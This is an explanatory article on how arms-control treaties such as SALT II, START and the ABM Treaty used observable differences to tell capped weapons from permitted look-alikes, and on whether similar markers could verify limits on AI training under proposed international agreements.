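# Functionally related observable differences between capped and permitted AI systems

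## What is a functionally related observable difference?

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature that shows whether a machine can do a job that a treaty limits. The term comes from SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The negotiators needed it because states that agree to limit one kind of thing but not a look-alike must be able to tell the two apart.

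Suppose two states agree to cap their bombers but not their tankers and patrol aircraft, some of which share an airframe with a bomber. If neither state can tell the versions apart from a distance, one could cheat by parking extra bombers among its tankers, and an honest state would have no good way to answer an accusation of cheating. A *capped system* is one that an agreement bans or limits in number, scale or ability. A *permitted system* is one that the same agreement leaves free, though it may look very much like a capped one. People drafting agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same problem of telling the two apart. Very large AI models correspond to the bombers, and ordinary AI services running on the same chips correspond to the tankers.

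States have sometimes set limits without solving this problem. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out, neither could confirm the other's.

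### The type rule

SALT II's negotiators started from a deliberately broad "type rule", under which every item of a type counted as capped if any one of them was. They applied it to aircraft, missiles and launchers. Once a state had tested a missile with several separately aimed warheads, for example, all missiles of that type counted as multiple-warhead missiles, including any that carried only one. An official history of the talks, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists such counting rules among the provisions the two sides included specifically for verification.

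The advantage is that a monitoring state only has to recognise the type, count the examples and know one fact about the type as a whole. Nobody has to look inside each machine. If there is any doubt, the owner must accept the higher count.

But the rule also catches machines that really can't do the job. SALT II set an overall ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250, so every harmless aircraft that counted as a bomber would have used up a place that its owner could have given to a real weapon. FRODs let owners avoid this. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, included in FAS's full text of SALT II (1979), an airplane that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber was exempt if it had FRODs indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. An owner could also remove an aircraft from the count by converting it for other work, if the conversion gave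 it FRODs that the other side could see.

### Looking from outside

Each state had to check the other's compliance from a distance, without entering its territory. It did this through national technical means (NTM), its own remote monitoring systems. The Congressional Research Service gives photo-reconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance as examples, and adds that both governments would run these systems with or without a treaty, for ordinary intelligence purposes. The phrase is older than SALT. A historical paper released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, traces it to talks on banning nuclear tests, in which "existing means of detection" in 1961 had become "national technical means" by 1963.

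The United States and the Soviet Union did not admit each other's inspectors to their missile and bomber bases until the late 1980s. In 1979, when they signed SALT II, a difference was therefore useful for verification only if a satellite or listening post could detect it, as with differences in size, shape, layout or behaviour in tests. To protect this monitoring, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification (NTM) and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that would impede verification. The ban on concealment also covered encrypting the radio data from missile tests when encryption would impede checking a treaty limit.

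SALT II was never ratified. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and each government then said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan abandoned that policy in May 1986. The two governments therefore observed the definition of a FROD for only a few years, and only as a political commitment, which is a reason for caution about treating it as a proven tool.

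### The definition, piece by piece

The FAS text defines FRODs as "differences in the observable features of airplanes which indicate whether or not" those airplanes can perform a given mission. These differences "shall be verifiable by national technical means", and the text allows "cooperative measures" to help with verification.

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) has to be a feature of the airplane itself. The name of its squadron, the base where it is parked, and promises about the airplane do not qualify.

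The difference must also bear on what the airplane *can* do. An aircraft that has never carried a bomb, and whose owner intends that it never will, still counts if it could carry one. This was a shrewd choice, since intentions can't be observed and can change quickly. The negotiators also had to specify the mission, which they did less neatly by naming three: heavy bomber, bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, and bomber equipped for long-range air-launched ballistic missiles. A feature that rules out one of these may not rule out another. For future aircraft, they defined the heavy bomber's mission only by comparison with bombers of the time, and left the criteria for a joint American-Soviet commission to settle later.

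"Indicate" is weaker than "prove", which fits the standard of the time. In the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. They did not expect certainty, and political leaders had to judge what ambiguous evidence meant. A FROD only had to be good enough that a state could not secretly build up a dangerous force.

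A difference is verifiable by NTM only if the other side's equipment can detect it. A difference that is obvious to the owner's engineers is no use if a foreign satellite can't resolve it. The owner may make the difference easier to detect, which is the purpose of the cooperative measures. SALT II didn't specify these measures, but the 1991 START treaty required each side to leave certain weapons on display for a time so that the other's satellites could photograph them.

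The negotiators also accepted a looser standard, the *externally observable difference*, which distinguishes two versions without proving that either is unable to do the mission. They used it for bombers already in service, to tell those equipped for long-range cruise missiles from those that were not. Both versions were already capped as heavy bombers, so the only open issue was whether a given aircraft also came under a tighter sub-limit. A mistake about that would have mattered less than a mistake about whether something was a bomber at all, which is probably why they accepted a weaker sign.

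### Paint, locks and bomb bays

Three imaginary ways of marking an airplane as "not a bomber" show how the two halves of the term, *functional* and *observable*, come apart.

The owner might paint its tankers white. A satellite can see the color easily, but paint doesn't affect an airplane's ability to drop bombs. A ground crew can also undo or fake the marking in a day or two, so relying on it means trusting the owner.

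Or the owner might install a software lock that stops the crew from releasing any weapon. The aircraft can't do the mission while the lock is in place, but nobody outside can see the lock, and a technician may be able to remove it without leaving the hangar.

Or the owner might build the aircraft without a bomb bay. The aircraft then can't carry bombs internally, and a camera overhead or alongside can see smooth skin where the doors would be. The missing bay accounts for both the lost capability and the visible difference. (Someone would still have to check for bombs or missiles under the wings.) The SALT II negotiators had this sort of difference in mind.

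Another advantage of a missing bomb bay is that adding one takes a factory and a good deal of time. The definition of a FROD doesn't require a difference to be hard to reverse. It concerns what an airplane can do as it stands, and the negotiators dealt with conversion under separate provisions. Observable differences in large metal objects do tend to be hard to reverse, because a change big enough to see from orbit is usually slow to undo, but there's no general reason why observable differences should be.

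The US Air Force made a change much like the software lock when it converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It did this to comply with New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, it removed a code-enabling switch, an interconnection box and some cable connectors. The difference was functional but hard to see, and Russia complained that it could not confirm that the aircraft had lost their nuclear role. It was also cheap to undo. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites an Air Force estimate of about $4.5 million to restore roughly 30 of the bombers, or some $150,000 each.

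START addressed this difficulty in 1991 by treating functional and external differences separately. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, also on the FAS site, explains that functional differences make one item truly different from another but may not be visible from the outside. Where they weren't, the owner had to add an external difference. The other side could then identify the version from the external difference, and an inspector could confirm the functional one up close. The owner chose the features, with an implicit duty to make them meaningful. This approach depended on inspectors, whom SALT II did not have.

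### The AI vocabulary

Before asking whether anything similar could work for AI, we need to know what the objects are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives definitions that most people in the field would recognise.

An AI *model* is a program that turns inputs, such as a written question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most modern models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly the units influence one another. They are stored in a large computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. An AI *system* is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as an interface, filters and web access. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains the model GPT-5.

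*Training* sets a model's weights by showing it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting the weights a little each time. The main stage takes weeks or months and, for the leading models, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of *AI chips*, which are processors that do very many calculations at once. Companies house them in *data centres*, large collections of networked computers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually with far less computation. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. *Inference* is running the finished model, as when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Training and inference can use the same chips.

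A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total measures how much computation a training run used. Several proposed agreements set their limits in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities.

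An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would do about 8 × 10^15 a second in training. At that rate, they would take about 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or four years, to reach the banned level, and about two weeks to reach the level at which monitoring begins.

This draft distinguishes capped from permitted systems in exactly the old sense. It caps a new training run of 10^25 FLOP but permits inference on an existing model, even on identical hardware in the data centre next door. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their monitoring of chips by determining whether the chips are doing training or inference.

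The last pair of terms describes breadth. A *narrow system* does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results, while a *general system* does many unrelated tasks. The border between them is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structures of diverse biological molecules as general because people can adapt them to various other tasks, though many readers would call a protein predictor narrow.

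### Use and ability

A *marker* is any feature proposed for telling capped AI systems from permitted ones. Negotiators might want markers for two different distinctions, military versus civilian AI and general versus narrow systems.

Whether an AI system is military depends on its use. The same weights might summarise patient records in a hospital and intercepted messages in an army headquarters. SALT II's negotiators mostly avoided questions about use by asking what an airplane was able to do. That worked because dropping bombs requires equipment that refuelling other aircraft doesn't. A FROD for military AI would need some comparable ability or piece of equipment that the military job requires and the civilian job doesn't.

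Whether a system is general depends on what it can do, so this is the kind of question a FROD can answer. But AI has no equivalent of the bomb bay, a visible feature that shows what an aircraft can do. A model's abilities lie in its weights, and a satellite picture of a data centre reveals nothing about them. Even experts who have the weights can't reliably tell what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that treaty verification has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that could detect harmful outcomes in advance. That seems right for now, though it somewhat overstates how objective treaty verification has been, since interpreting the measurements took a lot of judgement. It may also be possible to change this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*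 (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed, and suggests that research could make offensive and defensive uses easier to tell apart.

The distinction between narrow and general AI systems does not match the one between military and civilian systems. Missile guidance software is narrow and military, while a consumer chatbot is general and civilian. A cap based on a reliable marker of generality would therefore cover the chatbot but not the missile software. Negotiators would have to decide whether they were worried about generality or military use before looking for a marker.

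## How did arms treaties tell nuclear bombers and missiles from permitted ones?

Under SALT II, a machine counted as capped if it was indistinguishable from a capped one by satellite. The two governments applied this default to aircraft, missiles and silos, and some proposed AI agreements have since copied it. The negotiators also made exceptions, several of which seem to have come from bargaining more than from technical reasons.

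### The Fourth Agreed Statement

SALT II's Fourth Agreed Statement sets out the rules for aircraft, starting with heavy bombers in general. The negotiators had listed the existing types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. All airplanes of those types counted unless FRODs exempted them. "Bombers" meant airplanes of types first built to carry bombs or missiles, so an American KC-135, originally built as a tanker, needed no FRODs, while a Soviet tanker built on a bomber's airframe did. A separate article closed the loophole this left by banning the conversion of airliners to carry missiles.

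Cruise missiles are small pilotless jets that fly to their targets on wings. Nobody can reliably work out their range or warhead from the outside, so the negotiators relied on demonstrated capability. Once a state had flown one missile of a type more than 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Any type of bomber equipped for such missiles then counted as a heavy bomber, however small. An owner who wanted to keep some aircraft of that type out of the count had to give them functionally related observable differences (FRODs).

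For bombers that already counted as heavy, an external difference alone was enough to distinguish those equipped with cruise missiles from the rest. SALT II set a sub-limit of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and cruise-missile bombers together, and no more than 1,200 of those could be missiles. Each side could therefore have 120 cruise-missile bombers without giving up any of its 1,200 missiles, but had to give up one missile for each additional bomber. The United States had more than five hundred B-52s, many of them in storage. Without a visible difference, the type rule would have counted all of them under the sub-limit as soon as the Air Force equipped the first one with cruise missiles.

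According to the aviation-history site AirVectors, the Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with cruise missiles starting in 1982 and added small extensions called "strakelets" to the front of their wing roots so that they could be recognized. Strakelets play no part in launching a missile, and because they marked the capped version of the aircraft, a country could have cheated by leaving them off. That weakness seems tolerable for a sub-limit, particularly since each of these aircraft carried up to twelve missiles under its wings, where they might show up in photographs. The counting worked well enough that the eventual breach was unambiguous. In November 1986, six months after Reagan gave up observing the treaty, the Air Force put its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service, which took the United States over the sub-limit of 1,320.

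The last part of the statement covers bombers carrying air-to-surface ballistic missiles, which are rockets dropped from an aircraft. Neither side had any, but each such bomber would have counted against the overall ceiling once for every missile it was equipped to carry on one mission. If a type could carry ten, a side that failed to distinguish a harmless aircraft of that type would have lost ten places under the ceiling instead of one.

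### Tankers, submarine hunters and silos

The best-known use of FRODs on a named aircraft involved Myasishchev bombers that the Soviet Union had turned into tankers. In the SALT II text that FAS reproduces, it promised to give all 31 tankers FRODs within six months of the treaty's entry into force. This would have let it keep more weapons. At signing, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, so it already had to remove 254 to reach the final ceiling of 2,250. Counting the tankers would have raised that to 285. Altering 31 elderly tankers must have been much cheaper than scrapping 31 missiles. But the United States never ratified SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force and the six-month period never began.

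The negotiators treated the Tupolev-142 more leniently. It is a submarine hunter that the Soviet Union developed from the Tupolev-95 bomber, and a strict reading of the type rule would have required the Soviet Union to show that it couldn't do a bomber's job. The negotiators instead declared Tupolev-142s a different type "in their current configuration" and exempted them from the Fourth Agreed Statement. They added that the exemption set no precedent, which suggests they knew it looked inconsistent with the rule. The United States also got a named exemption, for 177 old Atlas and Titan I missile launchers that it had retired and partly dismantled.

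The default worked against the Soviet Union at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine. Both held single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles, in silos too similar for American analysts to tell apart with confidence. The two governments agreed to count every silo there as holding a multiple-warhead missile. As a result, missiles that the Soviet Union said had one warhead each used up places under the tighter sub-limit for multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union could have avoided this by building a visibly different silo for each type, but it had dug these silos before anyone agreed on the rule.

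The negotiators required that any silo either side built or substantially altered after the treaty entered into force show from the outside whether its missile had multiple warheads. Projects already under way were exempt. This seems sensible, since a visible difference costs much less to include in a design than to add to a finished silo.

### The Backfire

When the United States and the Soviet Union first prepared for arms talks in 1968, they agreed to leave bombers out. Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* says that one American reason was that strategic aircraft were hard to tell from tactical ones. Croker, an Air Force colonel, wrote this case study at the State Department in 1979–80, when opponents of SALT II often cited the Backfire against the treaty.

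The Backfire was a Soviet swing-wing bomber that could plainly attack Western Europe and ships at sea. Whether it could attack the United States depended on the assumed flight plan. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), which criticized Carter's handling of the issue, cited recent estimates of its range from 3,500 to 6,000 miles. It also quoted former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that a Backfire could reach almost any American target if the crew flew one way and landed in a third country. If it started from an Arctic base and refuelled in the air, it could also return home.

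A satellite photograph can't show how far a bomber can fly. Range depends on altitude, speed, payload and whether the crew is willing to fly one way, and none of these changes how the airframe looks. The nearest thing to a functionally related observable difference was a refuelling probe above the nose, which Western observers had photographed. The Soviet Union later removed the probes, but a probe is much easier to reinstall than a bomb bay.

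Croker explains that the American negotiators could not easily argue about refuelling, because American bombers depended on it heavily and Washington wanted to keep its own tanker fleet out of the talks. They argued instead from the Backfire's range without refuelling, but the evidence on that was marginal, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed. Inside the American delegation, a working group on definitions became so acrimonious that by May 1975 the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, had ordered it to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

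The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Backfire counted, but it was exempted. According to the Heritage Foundation, the exemption was widely seen as a trade for the Soviet Union dropping its demand for limits on the FB-111 and other American aircraft based within range of Soviet territory. Johnson judged that Moscow would never accept the Backfire under the ceiling, since it would have had to dismantle other weapons. At the Vienna summit, Brezhnev gave Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or any other means, and would not build more than the current 30 a year. Satellites could help to check the production rate, but the assurance about range was a promise about intentions, which FRODs were supposed to make unnecessary.

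FRODs belong to individual airplanes, so the treaty's definition also didn't account for tankers extending a medium bomber's range by refueling it. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep its Myasishchev tankers outside the ceiling once they had visible differences, and it left the Backfire outside too. The Heritage paper pointed out that if the Soviet Union built enough tankers, the dispute about the Backfire's range would no longer matter. I don't think a better definition of a bomber could have fixed this.

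### The SS-20 and the SS-25

By 1987 the two governments were ready to let inspectors in, and they soon needed them to tell two Soviet missiles apart. The INF Treaty of that year banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This covered the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile with one. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, although the Soviet side declared that they were not interchangeable. Crews moved both missiles in closed canisters, so satellite images of an SS-25 base could not rule out that a canister held an SS-20.

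Some American inspectors lived outside the factory gate at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, and checked what came out. Others visited missile bases with neutron detectors. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through a canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so an inspector could identify the missile without opening the canister.

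The treaty banned missiles by range, which a neutron count doesn't measure. The detector worked because the number of warheads happened to identify the type of missile, and the type determined the range. If the Soviet Union had put a single warhead on the SS-20, the inspectors would have needed another test. Because Soviet designers had reused a missile's shape, both countries also had to bear the expense of a permanent American presence at a Soviet missile factory. The B-52's wing-root extensions involved no such expense.

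### Converted bombers and sealed tubes

After the Cold War, the United States wanted to keep flying bombers it no longer needed for nuclear war, without having them count as nuclear. START's test for whether two versions of a weapon were "distinguishable", which combined external differences with inspection, suited this new problem.

The treaties classified bombers by what they could do rather than how they were used. The Air Force ended the B-1B's nuclear mission in the 1990s, but the aircraft still counted as a nuclear bomber for years because it could have carried out that mission. The Air Force didn't finish converting the fleet until 2011. Technicians welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for the external missile pylons and removed the cable connectors in the weapons bays that would have carried arming signals to a nuclear bomb. Under New START, which had just replaced START,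 Russian inspectors could return to check that a converted B-1B was still incapable of using nuclear weapons.

The Air Force converted B-52Hs next, between 2015 and 2017. It had planned 42 conversions but lost one of the aircraft in an accident. Besides the parts removed inside, the difference was visible from outside, because nuclear-capable B-52Hs had a pair of triangular fins about 30 centimetres long near the tail and the converted ones did not. The fins were reportedly dead antennas from old jamming equipment.

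The fins worked well as a signal. The Nautilus Institute (2024) looked for them in photographs, many taken by amateur enthusiasts, for its guide to the aircraft, and classified 75 of the 76 active bombers with high confidence. When a journalist reported in March 2023 that a "nuclear-capable" B-52 had exercised with South Korea, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out from a video that it had no fins.

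But the photographers saw only a sign of the conversion. Removing a dead antenna doesn't stop an airplane from dropping a nuclear bomb, and the Nautilus Institute accepts that missing fins don't by themselves prove a conversion. The missing fins were a signal to Russia that the Air Force had made changes inside, which Russian inspectors could examine on a sample aircraft. Kristensen knew of no public document that explained the fins, and had learned what they meant from Air Force officials. The fins were easy to check from outside, but verification depended on whether the inspectors believed what they saw inside.

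Arms treaties did not tell nuclear bombers and missiles from permitted ones. On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia announced that it could not confirm the conversion of 41 American bombers or of 56 missile tubes on American submarines. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint about the bombers concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay, which the inspection rules gave Russia no way to test.

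The disagreement is clearer with submarine tubes. The US Navy had disabled four tubes on each of its fourteen Trident submarines by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the covers shut. New START also allowed a more drastic method, shortening or narrowing the tube until the smallest missile no longer fitted. An inspector could have confirmed that change with a tape measure, which would have made it almost as easy to verify as a missing bomb bay. But any one of the listed methods was enough, and the Navy chose one that was easier to undo. Russia was partly responsible, since the negotiators reportedly kept the methods flexible in part because Russia had complained about the cost of START's methods. According to TWZ, it is unclear how much work it would take to reactivate the tubes.

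The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes stayed disabled. This was a good answer on reversibility but a weaker one on confirmation, because the treaty did require that the other side be able to confirm the result. If a conversion was ambiguous, the owner had to hold a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince the other side, and no third party could settle the dispute. The two sides considered a joint statement recording their disagreement but never issued one.

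The American answer also depended on the inspections continuing. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response that year, according to the State Department's (2025) report on the treaty's implementation. An easily reversible conversion is acceptable as long as the other side can return to check it. Without inspections, the other side has to rely on the owner's word and the absence of a fin.

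### After New START

The expiry of New START removed the last legal reason to keep the converted bombers conventional. Congress had already authorised the Air Force to restore their nuclear capability, with a target of finishing by the end of 2029. Officials cited in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) expected to fit the work into scheduled maintenance, and one called it "relatively easy". The conversions were partly designed to be easy to reverse. An owner that expects a treaty to end has good reason to prefer a difference it can remove, and Scappatura and Tanter quote Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, describing the conversions as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

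The military value of the restored bombers is less clear. Scappatura and Tanter calculate that going from 46 nuclear-capable B-52s to 76 would raise the number of cruise missiles the fleet could carry from 920 to 1,520, which they call a substantial expansion. But by their figures, the Air Force has only about 500 such missiles for its B-52s, and the existing nuclear bombers can already carry them all. The extra aircraft would add flexibility at once, but would add firepower only if the Air Force also bought more missiles.

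The authority is discretionary, and in June *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (Liang, 2026) still gave the number of B-52Hs certified for nuclear roles as about 42, a Federation of American Scientists estimate slightly below the Nautilus count. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START. That period ran out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital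 to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that is still far from an agreement on which bombers count.

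## How did the ABM Treaty handle air-defence missiles that might be upgraded?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, capped defences against long-range nuclear missiles but permitted defences against aircraft. Both kinds of defence consist of radars and guided rockets, so an owner might turn an air defence into a missile defence by improving the parts. The SALT II bomber rules mostly concerned what an aircraft could already do, but the ABM Treaty also had to deal with possible upgrades.

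The two governments limited missile defences because each expected the other to answer a good defence by building more missiles to overwhelm it. Henry Kissinger made this argument to Congress in June 1972, according to Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001). The treaty banned any defence of a whole country but allowed each side two small sites, each with at most 100 interceptors (rockets that destroy incoming missiles or warheads). A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per side.

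### Ten thousand launchers

In October 1972, the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 launchers for surface-to-air missiles at some 1,100 sites, and about 4,000 air-defence radars, according to the Office of the Historian's American *National Intelligence Estimate*. If only one launcher in fifty had worked against nuclear missiles, these launchers would have added about 200 interceptors to the 200 that the treaty then allowed.

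Shooting down a warhead is much harder than shooting down an airplane. Airplanes are large, fairly slow and usually below 30 kilometres. A warhead from a long-range missile is small, climbs hundreds of kilometres into space and comes back at about 7 kilometres a second. Hitting it takes a radar that can find a small object far away, an interceptor that accelerates very hard, and a quick reaction. The Soviet Union might have added these to its existing air-defence sites, or used its big early-warning radars to direct the smaller ones. Satellites could be used to count the launchers, but not easily to determine what the missiles and radars could do.

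American analysts had worried about such upgrades since the mid-1960s, when they found unfamiliar launch sites near Tallinn in Estonia. The title of a 1964 report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, *Comparison of Tallinn AMM/SAM Launch Complex with Elements of SSATC, USSR*, left open whether the missiles there were anti-missile missiles (AMM) or surface-to-air missiles (SAM). In 1967, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that an official estimate took too little account of the Tallinn system's possible use against missiles. CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* traces the "SAM upgrade issue" to a 1965 estimate.

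The Tallinn system, which became known in the West as the SA-5, was the main concern during the treaty talks. In the 1980s the concern shifted to the newer SA-10 and especially the SA-12, a mobile system that the Soviet Union had designed to stop short-range missiles as well as aircraft. The treaty permitted such defences partly because the United States had insisted on it, wanting to keep the option of defending Europe against short-range Soviet missiles.

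### The two bans in Article VI

In Article VI of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to make its air-defence equipment, or any other missiles, launchers and radars outside the permitted ABM systems, able to stop strategic missiles or their warheads in flight. Each also promised not to test such equipment "in an ABM mode" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, 2000).

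The capability ban covered what a system could do, even if no one had tested it. The test ban covered demonstrated capability, as SALT II's 600-kilometre rule for cruise missiles later did. A test also affected every missile of the same type, because the treaty's definition of an ABM interceptor included any missile "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The treaty banned all mobile land-based missile defences, so a forbidden test of a mobile system such as the SA-12 could have made the whole type illegal.

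The test ban was much easier to check. A missile's capability depends on things like its guidance, acceleration and radar power, most of which a foreign government can only estimate. A 1987 CIA paper said that whether Soviet air defences could counter strategic missiles "has proven difficult to determine", and that people disagreed about how far the SA-12 could be upgraded. But to test an interceptor, the owner has to fly a target missile and launch the interceptor at it while the radars are transmitting. The other side can measure the target's path and speed with its own radars and other sensors.

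The owner would also need many tests before trusting the system in a war. The SA-12 reportedly hit its target only once in 20 tests against short-range missiles, which are easier to hit than strategic ones. A ban on testing therefore made it hard for either side to gain a defence it could rely on, even if the equipment had some hidden ability to stop strategic missiles.

The capability ban also had no agreed threshold. In 1990 the first Bush administration acknowledged that almost any air-defence missile has some ability to counter ballistic missiles. It interpreted the ban as covering only capabilities that were militarily significant, but the United States and the Soviet Union had never agreed how to measure military significance.

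The negotiators restricted the location of large early-warning radars, which have a legitimate use but can also support missile defence. Article VI required new ones to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. A radar there covers very little of its own country's airspace, so it is poorly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior. Location was a useful marker because a radar the size of a large building, unlike a bomber, can't be moved to another base. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites could photograph the building, and it was the clearest violation that either side found.

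### What counted as a test?

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", so the United States issued its own definition when it signed. An interceptor met the definition if the owner tested it in any of these ways:

- against a target that flew like a strategic ballistic missile
- alongside a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range
- at an altitude too high for shooting down aircraft

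A radar counted as "tested in an ABM mode" if it took measurements of a target that flew like a strategic ballistic missile, during the target's re-entry, or if it took measurements alongside an ABM test. The United States exempted radars used for range safety or to record the test.

The Soviet Union did not consider this statement binding. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw an SA-5 radar operating during missile-defence tests at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. The Soviets might have been using it for safety or to practise missile defence. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions, and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the commission produced an Agreed Statement defining a test in an ABM mode.

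The 1978 text is classified, but American officials have described parts of it. A radar counted if it guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile, but only while an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor. An interceptor counted if its target flew like a strategic missile during the part of the flight used in the test. The two sides left out the American altitude criterion.

The 1978 definition was narrower than the one in the American statement of 1972. The Reagan and first Bush administrations relied on the American statement when they accused the Soviet Union of probably testing air-defence radars in an ABM mode. The Bush administration acknowledged that it knew of no violation of the 1978 definition, the only one both sides had accepted. Because that definition was secret, people outside the two governments could not judge such disputes.

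The Pentagon also had a simpler guide for its own tests. During the Senate's 1972 debate on the treaty, the Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, testified that tests of non-ABM defences should use targets no faster than 2 kilometres a second and intercept them no higher than 40 kilometres. These limits became known as the "Foster Box". According to the Congressional Research Service, when a test went outside the box, US officials reviewed it under the 1978 criteria rather than automatically treating it as a violation.

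A missile with a range of about 500 kilometres reaches roughly 2 kilometres a second, so the Foster Box's speed threshold was well below the speed of a strategic missile. Officials could set the threshold this low because crossing it only meant more scrutiny. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement similarly requires approval for mid-sized training runs. The Foster Box was an American rule, though, and the Soviet Union never agreed to it.

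### How fast is a strategic missile?

The dispute grew more serious after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better *theatre missile defences*, which protect troops and allies from missiles within a region. The most advanced was the Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD). A 1993 Pentagon review concluded that testing THAAD would not comply with the ABM Treaty as officials then understood it, according to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

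The difficulty was the word "strategic", which the treaty did not define either. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, after which the warhead coasts, so a missile has to reach a higher speed to travel further. These are approximate figures for the missiles in the dispute:

| Missile | Range | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-N-5, launched from submarines | 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s |
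| Chinese CSS-2, launched from land | 3,500 km | 5 km/s |
| Modern strategic missiles | Usually over 5,500 km | 7 km/s or more |

In 1972 the two governments had agreed that a land-based missile was strategic if it could fly 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the mainland United States and the Soviet Union. A range threshold didn't work for submarine missiles, because submarines can move closer before firing. The separate 1972 agreement on offensive weapons instead limited the number of submarines and launchers. Some of those launchers held the SS-N-5, so it counted as strategic even though its range was only 1,400 kilometres.

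By the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, but the precedent remained. China's CSS-2, a regional missile, could fly more than twice as far as the SS-N-5. If 1,400 kilometres was the lower limit for a strategic missile, a defence against the CSS-2 was a capped system even if it could do little against modern strategic missiles.

In November 1993 the United States proposed capping a defence only if its owner had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. A defence tested only against slower targets would be uncapped, even if it could in theory destroy faster ones.

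Russia replied early in 1994 by proposing a dividing line based on inherent capability. It wanted to cap any interceptor able to hit a target moving at 3 kilometres a second, whether or not it had been tested against one. It also wanted to limit the interceptors' own speed to 3 kilometres a second, restrict the power of their radars, and link their number and location to the threat. The proposed target speed was lower than even that of the SS-N-5 and, by my estimate, corresponds to a missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometres.

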